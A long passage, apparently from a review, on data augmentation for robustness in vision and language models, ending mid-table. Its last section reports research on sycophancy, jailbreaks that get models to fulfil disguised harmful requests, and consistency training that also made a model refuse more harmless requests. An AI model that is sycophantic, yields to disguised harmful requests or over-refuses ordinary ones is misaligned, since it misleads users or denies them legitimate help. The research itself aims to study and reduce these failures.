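Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether such gains carry over to images not altered by computer. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

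| Network and training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With restyled photographs | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

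Broad augmentation helped much more than extra labelled photographs, which makes sense because ImageNet's creators had asked for photographs and excluded drawings. It also improved accuracy on 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. But the best method tested misclassified more than half of the renditions.

The benefit disappeared when the test images came from a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google StreetView images of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. On shopfronts in France, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. French buildings and shop signs look different, and distorting the training images does not reproduce those differences.

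Taori and colleagues had studied the same question with other datasets and reached a more negative conclusion about natural shifts. Both conclusions could be right if, as Mintun and colleagues suggest, robustness to artificial corruptions carries over only to natural changes that resemble them.

### Large pretrained models

The largest vision models now learn from huge collections of web images, so it is hard to keep test corruptions out of their training data. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that scores on older benchmarks have reached a ceiling, and that it is unclear whether the models generalise better or have seen the distortions before. It introduces six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained at that scale.

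These distortions were very difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini. People also found them difficult, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers. In the 2018 experiments, people were more robust than networks to nearly every distortion the networks hadn't been trained on. Scale and wider training data appear to have closed this gap, which augmentation had only narrowed, though the comparison covers just six artificial distortions.

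Accuracy on clean images remains a poor guide to robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which the two were only weakly related. It also cites a study by Tu and colleagues of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In that study, sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the part that processes images, and fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular task, could weaken a previously useful bias toward shape.

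### Does a preference for shape cause robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a preference for shape makes a network more robust to corruptions, because noise, rain and snow easily disrupt local texture while an object's shape stays relatively stable. Their ImageNet-C results only partly support this. The network trained solely on restyled images, which had an 81% shape preference, had a mean corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. It did better on noise and low contrast but much worse on out-of-focus and brightened images. Its low accuracy on clean photographs partly explains its worse overall score. Training on restyled and ordinary images together reduced the mean corruption error to 69.3.

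*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) questions how shape preference is measured. It removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and left the objects unchanged. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on restyled images had raised scores on the original test. A higher score may therefore mean only that texture has less influence, not that the network processes shape better.

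The test images are also ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured how consistently people could identify the two cues, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shapes scored 0.73 but textures only 0.29, rising to 0.98 and 0.80 with a new set of clearer images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) goes further and rejects the original finding, based on experiments that suppress one kind of feature at a time.

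Supporters of a link between shape preference and robustness can cite *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which argues that training modelled on the development of human sight produces both. But when one change in training produces both, it is hard to tell whether either causes the other. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, for example, adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised shape preference from 19.5% to 30.7%. The same training directly makes a network more robust to noise, so the two would rise together even if shape preference had no effect on robustness.

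## Augmentations aimed at a known difference between domains

Engineers often know how new data will differ from the training data, so they don't have to rely on broad augmentations meant for unknown differences. A hospital that buys a tumour detector will stain its tissue samples in slightly different colours from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and a wildlife camera in a new place will have different trees behind the animals. Each hospital or camera is a domain, a source of data with its own characteristics. The engineer can vary those characteristics in the training examples so that the model stops relying on them. But some characteristics that differ between domains also help to predict the label, and an augmentation that removes them can make the model's predictions worse.

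### Four kinds of feature

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, classify features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label in domains outside the training data. For wildlife cameras, this gives four kinds of features.

| Kind of feature | Varies between cameras | Helps at new cameras | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
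| Object | No | Yes | The animal's shape |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |
| Robust, domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | The habitat |
| Spurious, domain-dependent | Yes | No | The number of trees in the background |

Habitat is useful for identifying the animal because the animal is often blurred, dark or half hidden. A large grey shape may well be an elephant in a Kenyan savanna, but not in a Guatemalan forest. The number of trees doesn't help at a new site, but it can seem useful in training. If only one camera has photographed a leopard, the two trees in front of that camera predict leopards very well.

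Gao and colleagues compare three types of augmentation. Generic augmentation changes only noise features, for example by flipping the image. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including both the trees and the habitat. Targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat.

### Why more photographs from the same cameras don't help

Suppose a linear model has to predict a site's dryness, which is 1 for dry sites and −1 for wet ones. Each photograph provides measurements of the site's dryness and the camera's colour tint, each with a noise variance of 0.1. Of the two training cameras, the one at the dry site happens to have a warm tint (1) and the one at the wet site a cool tint (−1).

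With unlimited photographs from these two cameras, least squares gives each measurement a weight of 1/2.1, or about 0.48. At a new dry site with a cool-tinted camera, the two contributions cancel, and the model predicts 0 on average instead of 1. More photographs from the same cameras don't fix this, because dryness and tint always agree in them. Randomising the tint reduces its weight to zero and raises dryness's weight to 1/1.1, so the average prediction at the new site becomes about 0.91. If the engineer randomises both measurements, the model predicts 0 everywhere.

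Gao and colleagues analysed the general case, with *D* training domains and *p* domain-dependent attributes. Each attribute varies between domains with variance τ², and examples from one domain scatter around its value with variance σ². The label depends on the useful attributes with weights β. Let γ² = τ²/σ² and

$$C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

The analysis assumes unlimited examples from each training domain and calculates how much a model's expected squared error on new domains exceeds that of the best possible linear model. Without augmentation, this excess is at least *C*(1 − *D*/*p*) when the number of domains, *D*, is smaller than the number of attributes, *p*. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because it only helps a model that has too few examples. With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess is exactly *C*, however many domains there are. With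 targeted augmentation, it shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D* once there are enough domains for the useful attributes alone.

The simulations used 5 useful attributes and 500 misleading ones, with τ² = 1 and γ² = 10. If β has length 1 and there are 250 training domains, the formulas give an excess error of at least 0.46 without augmentation, at least 0.91 with domain-invariant augmentation and at most about 0.03 with targeted augmentation. The figure for targeted augmentation assumes that the engineer can randomise all 500 misleading attributes without affecting the 5 useful ones.

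The simulations matched the theory with 100,000 examples. With only 5,000, generic augmentation also reduced the error, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples by their noise. At this smaller size, domain-invariant augmentation beat both generic augmentation and no augmentation with few domains, but not with many.

### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

Gao and colleagues then designed or adopted a targeted augmentation for each of three real datasets.

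The first, iWildCam, contains photographs of animals taken by 243 training cameras. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a camera that has recorded the same species. This changes the trees but roughly preserves the habitat.

In the second, Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in patches of tissue, and the training patches come from three hospitals. The augmentation calculates how much of each stain a patch contains and randomly changes those amounts. The shapes of the cells also differ between hospitals, because some treat more advanced cancers. The augmentation leaves these shapes unchanged because they are essential for the diagnosis.

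The third, BirdCalls, contains recordings of 31 bird species from nine training microphones. The software pastes a call onto a birdless recording from the same region, which preserves the sounds of local insects. It also varies the levels to imitate different microphone settings.

The comparison included several generic augmentations, such as RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations. It also included LISA, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), which blends examples of the same class from different domains. Three other methods train the network towards features that behave alike in every domain, without altering the examples. The scores for animals and birds are macro F1, which combines missed and false identifications for each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

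| Training method | Animals, new cameras (F1) | Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | Birds, new microphones (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| Mixup | 28.9% | 69.4% | 26.3% |
| RandAugment | 33.3% | 75.3% | – |
| Random sound filters | – | – | 31.8% |
| LISA | 29.6% | 73.6% | 29.4% |
| Matching feature statistics (DeepCORAL) | 30.3% | 62.3% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training against domain cues | 28.6% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
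| Invariant risk minimisation | 27.8% | 62.4% | 28.3% |
| Targeted augmentation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

Targeted augmentation did best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on tumours. It also improved results in the training domains, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. At the microphones used in training, software that removed background noise scored 75.4%, about the same as targeted augmentation (75.6%), but at new microphones the software scored only 31.6%.

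Gao and colleagues also tested whether preserving the habitat mattered, by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region. Scores in new domains fell from 36.5% to 34.7% for animals and from 37.8% to 33.7% for birds. Keeping the habitat helped, but the versions that ignored it still beat every other method in the table, so most of the improvement came from varying the backgrounds, whether or not the habitat matched. This resembles the simulations with few examples more than the theorem, in which randomising everything leaves a large error.

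The benefit was smaller for CLIP, which had already learned from a huge collection of images and captions. When CLIP was fine-tuned on the same data, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on tumours from 96.0% to 97.1% and the score on animals from 43.5% to 45.5%. For both datasets, the training settings were chosen using another set of unseen domains, and an engineer may not have such a set.

### Augmentation as an imitation of an intervention

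*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) describes the same idea in terms of cause and effect. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. The country where a photograph was taken affects which animal and which landscape it shows. In Switzerland, for example, cows and green pastures are both common. The landscape therefore predicts the animal without causing it, and the prediction fails for a cow in a desert.

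An intervention would break this link by setting the landscape independently of the animal, but that would mean taking cows to deserts and photographing them. Augmentation can imitate the result by randomly altering the landscape in existing photographs. Let *h<sub>d</sub>* be the features that the domain causes, such as the colours of the landscape, and *h<sub>y</sub>* the features that the label causes, such as the shape of the animal. A process *F* turns them into an image. An alteration *a* is a valid imitation if it matches some change of *h<sub>d</sub>* to a new value *h<sub>d</sub>*′:

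$$a(F(h_d, h_y)) = F(h_d', h_y)$$

Altering the finished photograph must give the same image as changing the landscape and then taking the photograph. To meet this condition, an engineer has to know which features the domain affects, alter all of them, and leave the features that the label causes unchanged. Ilse and colleagues concede that in a real application, engineers usually can't check whether the condition holds.

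One test of this approach used coloured digits, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 80% or 90% of the training digits, depending on the domain, but for only 10% of the test digits. An ordinary network relied on colour and scored 17.1% on the test. Randomly changing the hue and position of the digits raised this to 74.1%, close to the maximum for shape alone.

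A second test used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, such as dogs and guitars. The networks were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Random colour changes raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%, with the largest gain on sketches. But when Ilse and colleagues applied every augmentation on their list, accuracy fell to 58.8%, worse than with none. Random rotation caused a drastic drop even on its own, although it leaves every label correct. People and animals are usually upright in pictures, and Ilse and colleagues argue that a network trained without rotation makes use of this.

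An imperfect augmentation can be better than none. In a synthetic regression task with five misleading and five useful features, adding noise to at least three of the misleading features reduced error on new data, even when some of the useful ones also received noise.

Ilse and colleagues select augmentations automatically, by training a classifier to recognise the domain of an altered image and choosing the alterations that make the domain hardest to recognise. For wildlife cameras, this procedure could favour removing the habitat, since the habitat helps to identify the camera. Ilse and colleagues want predictions that hold even if the link between domain and label breaks, while Gao and colleagues want good average results in new domains of the same general kind. The first aim suits a network that may have to recognise an elephant in a Guatemalan zoo, but a network that will only receive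 pictures from wildlife cameras would lose useful information by ignoring the habitat.

### Estimating an effect despite a hidden cause

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, apply the idea to a different problem, estimating the effect of inputs on an outcome. A hidden cause that influences both distorts the estimate. They consider outcome-invariant augmentations, which alter the inputs without changing their true effect on the outcome. The altered dataset then has the same distribution as data from an experiment that changed the inputs in the same way.

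Suppose the outcome is *y* = *x*₁ + *c*, where *c* is hidden and independent of *x*₁. A second input, *x*₂, is the sum of *c* and noise, each with variance 1. It has no effect on *y*, but least squares gives it a weight of 0.5 because it carries information about *c*. Adding more noise, with variance 2, to *x*₂ halves this weight to 0.25, which is closer to the true effect of zero. Adding noise to a third input that is unrelated to *c* or *y* does not change the fitted weights.

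Akbar and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally for linear models with Gaussian variables and unlimited data. In that setting, outcome-invariant augmentation never makes the estimate of the causal effect worse, and improves it if and only if it varies the inputs in a direction linked to the hidden cause. They recommend using such augmentations generously. Rotating pictures of people can still do harm, because the theorem concerns how well a model recovers a causal effect, while a model that only has to predict the label benefits from using upright posture as a clue to what a picture shows.

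Akbar and colleagues also proposed a stronger version that trains the model against the worst alterations in a wider range than the software samples. A setting α controls the width of this range, allowing the variance of the alterations to reach up to 1 + 1/α times the original. In one experiment, a photodiode measured the light from small images on a laptop screen while hidden LEDs interfered with both the photodiode and the camera recording the images. Ordinary augmentation with Gaussian noise improved the estimate of the images' effect on the photodiode, and the stronger version improved it further. The theorems require exact invariance, and the researchers leave approximate invariance to later work.

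### Which features a network learns first

These analyses mostly concern the best model for a given set of altered data. Training by gradient descent may end far from that model, so the order in which a network learns features also matters. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation changes this order.

In their example, a network learns to detect cows, and most photographs of cows also contain grass. The network may learn to detect grass first and then memorise the few cows in deserts by incidental details of those photographs. Its training loss is then low, so further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like. In black-and-white photographs, grass is mainly fine texture, so blurring weakens that signal and makes the cow's shape relatively easier to learn.

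The same can happen with a genuine feature that is rare, such as facing left when only 1% of the cows do. Shen and colleagues estimated how long a two-layer network takes to learn a genuine feature and how long it takes to memorise an image by its noise. The learning time is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of training images with the feature. The memorising time is proportional to *n*/*s*, where *n* is the number of images and *s* increases with the strength of the noise. The network learns the feature before it memorises the images only if ρ is well above *s*/*n*.

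If *n* = 1,000 and *s* = 20, this threshold is 2%, ignoring constant factors, so the network memorises the left-facing cows individually. Adding a mirrored copy of every image raises the share of left-facing cows to 50% and doubles the dataset to 2,000 images, which lowers the threshold to 1%. The network then learns both views. Nothing in the training pushes it to treat mirror images alike when they don't show cows, which fits the partial invariance that Azulay and Weiss found.

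How fast a network learns a spurious feature such as grass depends on how much more often the feature appears in one class than in the other. Shen and colleagues only sketch a proof of this, but they support the general idea with an experiment on CIFAR-10. Randomly shifting a spurious feature by up to two pixels in each pass through the data significantly improved test performance. The rest of each image stayed the same, so the network couldn't have gained by learning that objects look the same when shifted. This suggests that an augmentation can help by making a misleading feature slower to learn, even without erasing it. The theorems cover only a simplified network trained for a fixed time on inputs of very high dimension.

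### Blending across domains or rebalancing the data

LISA appears to target differences between domains without an engineer describing them. If it uses mixup to blend a camel in a desert with a camel in a pasture, the label stays "camel" while the landscape becomes a mixture, so the network should learn that the landscape doesn't matter. But *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) offers another explanation for why selecting pairs helps: it also changes how often each kind of example appears in training.

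Suppose 45% of the photographs show camels in deserts, 45% show cows in pastures, 5% show camels in pastures and 5% show cows in deserts. The software draws a photograph at random and then a partner with the same animal in the other landscape. For every camel in a desert, it therefore also draws one of the rare camels in a pasture. Counting both members of each pair, each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the photographs drawn. The landscape no longer predicts the animal, and this would be true even if the software never blended the pairs.

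*Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* found that the improvements from selective mixing were strongly correlated with how much the selection moved the training distribution toward the test distribution. This rebalancing also explains why opposite rules have worked, such as pairing the same class across domains and pairing different classes within one domain, since both can even out imbalances in the data. By the same reasoning, selection should stop helping when the test data are not more balanced than the training data.

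Rebalancing probably doesn't explain all of LISA's gains. Each hospital in Camelyon17 contributes equal numbers of patches with and without tumours, so hospital and label aren't linked, and LISA's rule for choosing pairs can only change how often each hospital appears. LISA still scored 8.4 points higher than training without augmentation in the tests by Gao and colleagues, and ordinary mixup, which doesn't select pairs, achieved half of that gain. On the wildlife photographs, LISA did slightly worse than no augmentation. An engineer can check whether blending helps by training on the same selected pairs without blending them.

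### When the engineer can't describe the difference

Targeted augmentation usually needs expert knowledge, and sometimes extra tools such as software that cuts animals out of images, but perturbing features in a network's hidden layers needs neither. In *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024) add a random displacement to an image's hidden features and keep its label. The displacement might correspond to a new background or texture. A small network, shared by all domains, learns how large the displacements should be, and training penalises those that stop the classifier from recognising the image. They combine this with VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the training domains.

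On four collections of images from several domains, this method reached an average accuracy of 67.1% in domains left out of training, compared with 64.6% for VREx alone, 64.8% for mixup and 63.8% for ordinary training. In the collection of wildlife camera photographs, accuracy rose from 38.8% with ordinary training to 44.3%. The method does not identify which features are misleading, so it displaces all features with the same probability, and only the penalty on wrong answers protects the useful ones.

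Augmentation can also take the difference from unlabelled images of the new domain, if they are available. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each image into waves. The strengths of the waves carry much of the image's colour and general style, while their positions carry most of its outlines. The method moves the strengths in a labelled image part of the way towards those in an image from the new domain and keeps the positions. It then adds a faint copy of the new-domain image, because mixing the strengths alone can blur details or leave artefacts.

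Wang and colleagues report gains over earlier generic methods of 3.0 points on wildlife, 4.9 on tumours, 6.4 on birds and 9.1 on classifying galaxies photographed by a different telescope. They also report better results than the augmentations that Gao and colleagues had tailored to the first three datasets. However, they used unlabelled images from the test domains, both for the augmentation and for an earlier round of training, whereas the models in the 2023 experiments were tested on cameras, hospitals and microphones from which they had received no data.

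## Rewritten text in language-model training

An engineer can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't adjust a word by a similarly small amount. Changing one word turns "The trial found no benefit" into "The trial found a benefit", which reverses the meaning. "Patients given treatment did no better" shares only one word with the original but means much the same. The number of changed words is a poor guide to whether a rewritten copy keeps the original meaning. Engineers often use a second language model to write the copies.

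A language model is a network that predicts text, usually one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training text needs no separate labels, because each token is first a target and then part of the input for predicting the next one. Rewriting a document therefore changes both the inputs and the targets. Each of the four alterations below relies on a different assumption.

| Alteration | Assumption | Example of a failure |
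|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | The new wording states the same facts | "May cause headaches" becomes "causes headaches" |
| Reordering | The statement still holds in the new order | "Every eagle is a bird" becomes "every bird is an eagle" |
| Adding inferences | The new statement follows from the training text | "Some pets are birds" and "some birds are eagles" lead to "some pets are eagles" |
| Wrapping a prompt in irrelevant text | The added text gives no reason to change the answer | The added text contains a correct hint |

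### Varied restatements of a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested paraphrasing and reordering on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in the same order, with the wording of each sentence drawn from about 50 templates. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it with the same questions about the other half.

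When trained on one biography per person, the network learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. The table shows the results with varied biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
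| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifiers could read the employer only just before it appeared in the text. The network could predict the employer from earlier details, such as the birth date, city and university, without linking it to the person's name. A question that gives only the name lacks most of those clues. When the network had trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the name. In some of those versions the employer comes straight after the name, so the network has only the name to predict it from.

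Both networks fit their training text, but only the second stored the facts in a form it could use to answer the questions. The results for birth dates support this explanation. The birth date always followed the name in the standard biographies, and even without augmentation the network answered 33% of the questions about it correctly.

Rewriting some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies appeared in only one version. Mixing questions into training from the start also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy without any rewriting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for learning facts rather than just memorising text.

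### Facts learned in one direction

In these biographies the name always comes first, and the questions also start from the name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested the opposite direction. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

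When the question followed the training order, the model named the right person for 96.7% of the descriptions and gave the right description for 50.0% of the names. The second figure is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the order was reversed, accuracy fell to 0.1% for names and 0.0% for descriptions, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on a third group of facts in both orders, to show that such statements are reversible, didn't improve the reversed results.

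Perin and Deny's image networks failed in a similar way, since seeing nine digits in every pose didn't teach them to recognise the tenth in a pose they hadn't seen it in. The training loss for language models explains much of the reversal failure. Predicting the next token of "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." adjusts the probability of the description given the name, but doesn't train the model to predict the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward statements gives the correct reversed answer no advantage over a wrong one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the problem to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. Models can easily reverse a statement when the original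 is in the prompt.

GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Newer models do better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked which facts each model could complete in the original context. On the facts it could complete, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the questions in the original direction and 74% of the reversed ones. When it could generate reasoning before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's because the questions and scoring were different.

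Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. Alternatively, a model given four names in the prompt could recall what it learned about each name in the original direction and compare the results with the question. It could do the same with candidates it generates while reasoning. Web text also states many well-known facts in both orders, so these tests don't show that a model can reverse a fact it has only seen in one order.

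Training on reversed text can teach a model to recall facts in the direction its original data leaves out. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. The backwards text isn't grammatical, but it makes the model predict a name from the description that originally followed it. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained the usual way with the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that the training objective matters too. GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

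Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what models learn from such methods. In one experiment, they trained a small model on 39,800 statements about invented relations, nearly all in both directions, but left out the reverse of 200 facts. With ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy on those 200 reversals was close to 0%. It rose to 99.5% when each complete statement was preceded by a copy with some parts hidden. A similar method raised a pretrained model's accuracy on the fictitious celebrities from near zero to 45.0%. In both cases, accuracy fell to 0% if the hidden parts never included the name that the reversed question asked for.

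The models' internal representations of the forward and reverse versions of a fact were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish such a pair from a pair of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. Their test can't rule out a more complicated link between them, but the results suggest that the training added the missing direction without giving the models a single fact they could use both ways.

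### Adding inferences to the training data

Models can reverse a statement in their prompt more reliably than one from their training data, so an engineer can use the first ability to compensate for weakness in the second. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand the fine-tuning data in two ways.

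1. They gave the model one sentence at a time and asked it to write paraphrases and reversals.
2. They put the whole training set in the prompt, picked out one document, and asked the model to write down what followed from combining it with the others.

They then added the results to the training set and fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the combined data. At test time the prompt contained only the question.

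Ordinary fine-tuning again gave almost no correct reversals on the fictitious celebrities. The model always picked names that had appeared as targets in training, whatever the description. It was almost perfect without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the whole training set, and fine-tuning on the expanded data worked about as well.

Another test used pairs of statements about invented categories, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because the model learned to associate "troff", "glon" and "yomp". But association is an unreliable guide, since the conclusion usually doesn't follow if "all" becomes "some". Putting the training data in the prompt worked much better, and fine-tuning on the expanded data improved the results further.

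The hardest test used a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The model had to combine facts from 2,200 short documents. Adding inferences to the training text again improved reversals and deductions, and often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. Unlike in the celebrity test, the model also got some reversals right after ordinary fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give the model another way to infer the answer. For example, if the text says that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help a model classify eagles as birds.

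Results remained poor for categories when the training text stated only their parent category. The method can add only the conclusions that the model draws from the data in its prompt, and any wrong conclusions also become training text. The expanded data could contain the reversed statements that the original data lacked, so the good results on reversals don't mean that the model learned to reverse facts in general.

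### Hiding different words on each pass

Text can also produce many different training examples without any rewriting. A standard language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a ten-token sentence gives the same ten prediction problems every time. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Any of the ten tokens can be the target, and each of the other nine can be visible or hidden, which gives 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120, different problems.

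The vicinity of a sentence then consists of copies of it with some words hidden. Unlike a paraphrase, these copies can't introduce a false statement, because the model is always trained to predict the original words. Some copies hide a name and show its description, which trains the model to go from description to name, the direction that the standard model misses. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds the condition that the model should learn the proper inverse of a relation, since just swapping the two ends of a statement can make it false.

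Diffusion models train on text with different words hidden on each pass, which should help most when text is scarce and training has to repeat it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that standard left-to-right (autoregressive) models were ahead at first, particularly near the amount of computation usually considered optimal for a given model. With many more passes through the same text, diffusion models overtook them and showed no sign of overfitting. The study gives a formula for the amount of computation at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones.

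Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. It came earlier for larger models and later with more or better text. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matching autoregressive one on 10 billion tokens of Python code, with a training budget of about 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 150 passes through the code.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion is necessary for this benefit. Ni and colleagues credit predicting tokens in any order, using more computation on each text, and the variety that comes from randomly hiding tokens. When they added noise to autoregressive models, the models improved but didn't match diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes the gain mainly to token dropout, the random hiding of input tokens. It reports that autoregressive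 models trained with dropout and weight decay matched or beat diffusion models.

Both sides agree that random corruption helps when text is repeated, but they disagree on whether it requires a different kind of model. The answer affects how much computation training needs, because diffusion models use more of it to learn more from the same data. If dropout and weight decay are enough, engineers can get much of the benefit with standard autoregressive models. Those models also perform better than diffusion models when text is plentiful and computation is limited.

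### Training a model to ignore a cue

Alterations can also target how a model behaves towards its users. A model may answer a question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when a user says they prefer it, which is called sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but fulfil it when the user disguises it, which is called a jailbreak. In both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt, so an engineer can use that response as the target for the altered prompt.

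Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced this method for language models. It has three steps.

1. Give the model a plain prompt and save its answer.
2. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the altered prompt.

The method doesn't need people to supply correct answers. It extends the model's own output for an example to nearby inputs, much as Chapelle and colleagues do with unlabelled examples and the consistency loss in AugMix does with images.

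Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a version that matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Let *h<sub>l,t</sub>* be the activations at layer *l* and token *t*, and let *h*⁰ be the same quantity in the model before training. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_{l,t}(\text{altered prompt}) - h^{0}_{l,t}(\text{plain prompt})\right\|^2$$

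The sum covers all *L* layers and the last *T* tokens, which are the same in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by copying the plain prompt's activations into a small model while it processed the altered prompt. The model then resisted the cue 86% of the time, up from 49%.

The table shows how often five Google models resisted a wrong answer suggested by the user, before and after each kind of training.

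| Model | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training on answers changed accuracy on the plain questions by less than two points in every model. The benefit was smallest for Gemini, which was already the most resistant.

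The effect on refusals was much larger. Training on answers reduced the average share of disguised harmful requests that Gemini fulfilled from 57.5% to 5.7% across two sets. But the share of harmless requests that it answered fell from 93.8% to 75.5%. Training on activations changed both less, to averages of 38.1% and 88.3%. The harmless requests were ones that look harmful, so the loss in ordinary use should be smaller. Irpan and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the model refused the plain request, so every target was a refusal, and the model could fit them by refusing more often in general. They expect adding harmless examples to reduce the problem.

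Their refusal tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar disguises, so they don't show how well the training works on new ones. Chua and colleagues separated the two for other kinds of cues, training GPT-3.5 only on prompts with suggested answers and then testing eight other influences on new sets of questions. The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

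| Influence on the answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
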